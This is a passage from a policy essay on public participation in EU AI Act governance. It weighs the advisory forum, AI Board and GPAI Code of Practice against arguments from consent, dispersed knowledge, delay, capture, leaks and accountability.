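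Only 36 of the forum's 174 members represent non-profit organisations, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law with its own seat on the forum, notes that the Act requires balanced representation. The count is only a rough guide to civil society's presence, because a trade association can also be a non-profit and some academics share civil society's concerns. Still, about a fifth is a small share for the groups that most often speak for people harmed by AI.

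The AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states. It has more influence than the forum, since it and the Commission jointly confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to comply. The Board's members answer to elected governments, which gives the public some indirect control.

Signatories also have the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Its fourth meeting was on 17 July 2026, four weeks after the forum's first. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the taskforce discussed clauses allowing a developer to go ahead because its competitors have released potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office insisted that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such clauses. How much extra danger competition can excuse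 is a matter for the public too, but the officials discussed it with the companies.

| Decision or task | Part played by outsiders | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptable level of risk | The provider says whether they have any influence | No right |
| Identifying and analysing risks | The provider may interview experts, lay people or affected groups | Optional consultation |
| Testing before release | Independent evaluators chosen by the provider | Required, with two exceptions |
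| Testing after release | Independent evaluators chosen by published criteria | Required, except for models no riskier than an assessed one; protected right to publish |
| Warning the AI Office of a dangerous model | Scientific panel | Legal power to issue an alert |
| Advising on how to apply the Act | Advisory forum | Consultation on request |
| Approving the Code | AI Board, with the Commission | Decision by governments |

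### The argument from consent

One argument for wider participation is that people cannot refuse the risk of an epidemic or a cyberattack on the power grid the way a patient can refuse a risky operation. Because they cannot individually consent to such a risk, they should at least have a say, through some fair procedure, in how much of it others may impose on them.

The provider also has a reason to accept too much risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €100 billion in damage, and its provider is worth €20 billion and can lose no more than that. The expected damage is €100 million a year, but the provider's expected loss is only €20 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for €50 million a year would be well worth it for society, but a provider that cared only about its owners would do without it and call the risk acceptable.

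Elected governments and the European Parliament passed the AI Act without deciding how much risk to allow, and the Code left that decision to the companies. Defenders of the current system can argue that the public had its say through these elected bodies, but the Act did not settle the level of risk. Caputo and colleagues criticise governments in general for leaving this question open.

A better objection is that people who would benefit from a model are affected too. A patient waiting for a new drug has an interest in faster progress, so consulting only possible victims would be unfair to her. The civil-society groups that claim to speak for the public are also unelected. The argument therefore supports having a public authority set at least a minimum standard for the four mandatory risks after hearing from people on both sides, but it does not justify giving civil-society groups a veto.

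The argument applies to any risk that people impose on others, including pollution from a single factory. But a factory's neighbours can negotiate with its owner or demand compensation. The people affected by a systemic risk are too numerous and scattered to do this, and the damage may exceed what the developer could pay. The case for involving more parties is therefore stronger when a risk is systemic.

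### The argument from dispersed knowledge

The other, practical argument is that harm that spreads through society passes through many organisations, and no single organisation knows enough to foresee all of it. A developer knows its model, a hospital knows how its staff use the model, and a bank knows which of its systems would fail together. The Partnership on AI's list of measures rests on a related point about control, which is also spread along the value chain.

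In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the victim had evidence of the attack, while OpenAI had the records of its agents' activity. Samwald and colleagues agree that information about the events leading to an incident is "often dispersed". They encourage providers to engage experts, lay people and affected groups, but let each provider choose which to ask.

Adding reviewers brings diminishing returns. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of spotting a particular danger, ten would together have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10), and the next ten would add only about 10 percentage points. If the first ten all had the same training and used the same tests, their chances would not be independent, and the tenth might add almost nothing. This is a reason to prefer a modest number of reviewers with different knowledge to a large group.

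The scientific panel has experts on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it plans to work on "socio-technical" risks too. The forum could supply knowledge that technical experts lack, such as how a benefits office treats people whom an AI system has wrongly flagged. The chairs warned in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the Office.

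However, people can supply knowledge without having a vote. The argument from dispersed knowledge justifies consultation, access for researchers and reporting channels, all of which the EU has to some extent. Only the argument from consent justifies giving people a share in deciding what risk is acceptable, and the EU gives them almost none.

### Delay

Critics of wide participation fear that it takes too long in a field where models change every few months. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out ten weeks late, though still three weeks before the duties began. Consulting a thousand people probably contributed to the delay. But the Commission was also giving a few American companies special access during those ten weeks, so the delay cannot be blamed entirely on civil society.

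The Commission caused the longer delay by failing to set up the forum. Applications closed in September 2025, and choosing the members took nine months. Over 35 civil-society groups and researchers complained in April 2026. In their letter, reproduced in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency surrounding the establishment*, they said that discussions were taking place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board. By June, it was too late for the forum to advise on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses, or on most of the negotiations over the 2026 amendments to the Act. A standing body removes the need to assemble participants afresh each time, but it has to be in place when decisions are made.

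### Capture by well-funded groups

The EU's experience strongly supports the worry that rich participants will dominate. Large companies had their own workshops and enough staff to follow every draft, and they got several changes they wanted, including weaker copyright duties. But external evaluation stayed in the Code despite the industry's opposition, and Meta disliked the result enough to refuse to sign. Project DISCO, an industry-backed site, complained that the drafting had gone off track early in the process.

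This is an argument for an open process on equal terms. If the process were closed, companies would still talk to officials, and nobody else would be there to object. The Commission could publish the minutes of its meetings with providers, meet other groups at the same stage of each draft, and pay small organisations for their time. All three would cost little compared with enforcing a bad rule.

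### Leaks of dangerous information

An evaluator who learns how a model helps make a pathogen could pass the method on, carelessly or on purpose. To limit this risk, the Code gives the AI Office full reports, requires evaluators to have proper security, and gives the public summaries without sensitive details. Providers can also hold back an evaluator's findings for longer than usual if publication would materially increase the risk.

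The panel has existed for only six months, so its record is little evidence of whether such precautions work. The known leaks from the drafting are lobbying papers by Google and Microsoft, which were embarrassing rather than dangerous. In any case, the worry applies mainly to technical evaluation, since people can discuss whether a 1 per cent chance of a serious attack is acceptable without knowing how to carry one out.

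### Weakened accountability

If outsiders help make a decision, the developer can later say that the outsiders approved it. The Code largely prevents this for individual models, because evaluators report what they find but the company decides whether to proceed. Commitment 8 also requires the company to name the people responsible. Even following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

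The danger of mistaking attendance for agreement is greater for the rules themselves. IAPP reported that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders". That description covers both companies that met the chairs in person and people who could send only emojis. Some civil-society participants expected this problem. One told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying would let officials "rubber stamp" the result, while leaving might make it even weaker. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing what each group advised and why they rejected any of that advice.

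The next opportunity is the review of the Code, due by July 2027. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has promised a review at least every two years. Before then, the Commission could ask the advisory forum how much the public should have to accept of each risk that the Code requires providers to assess, and publish a reasoned reply. The Act already allows it to request such an opinion.
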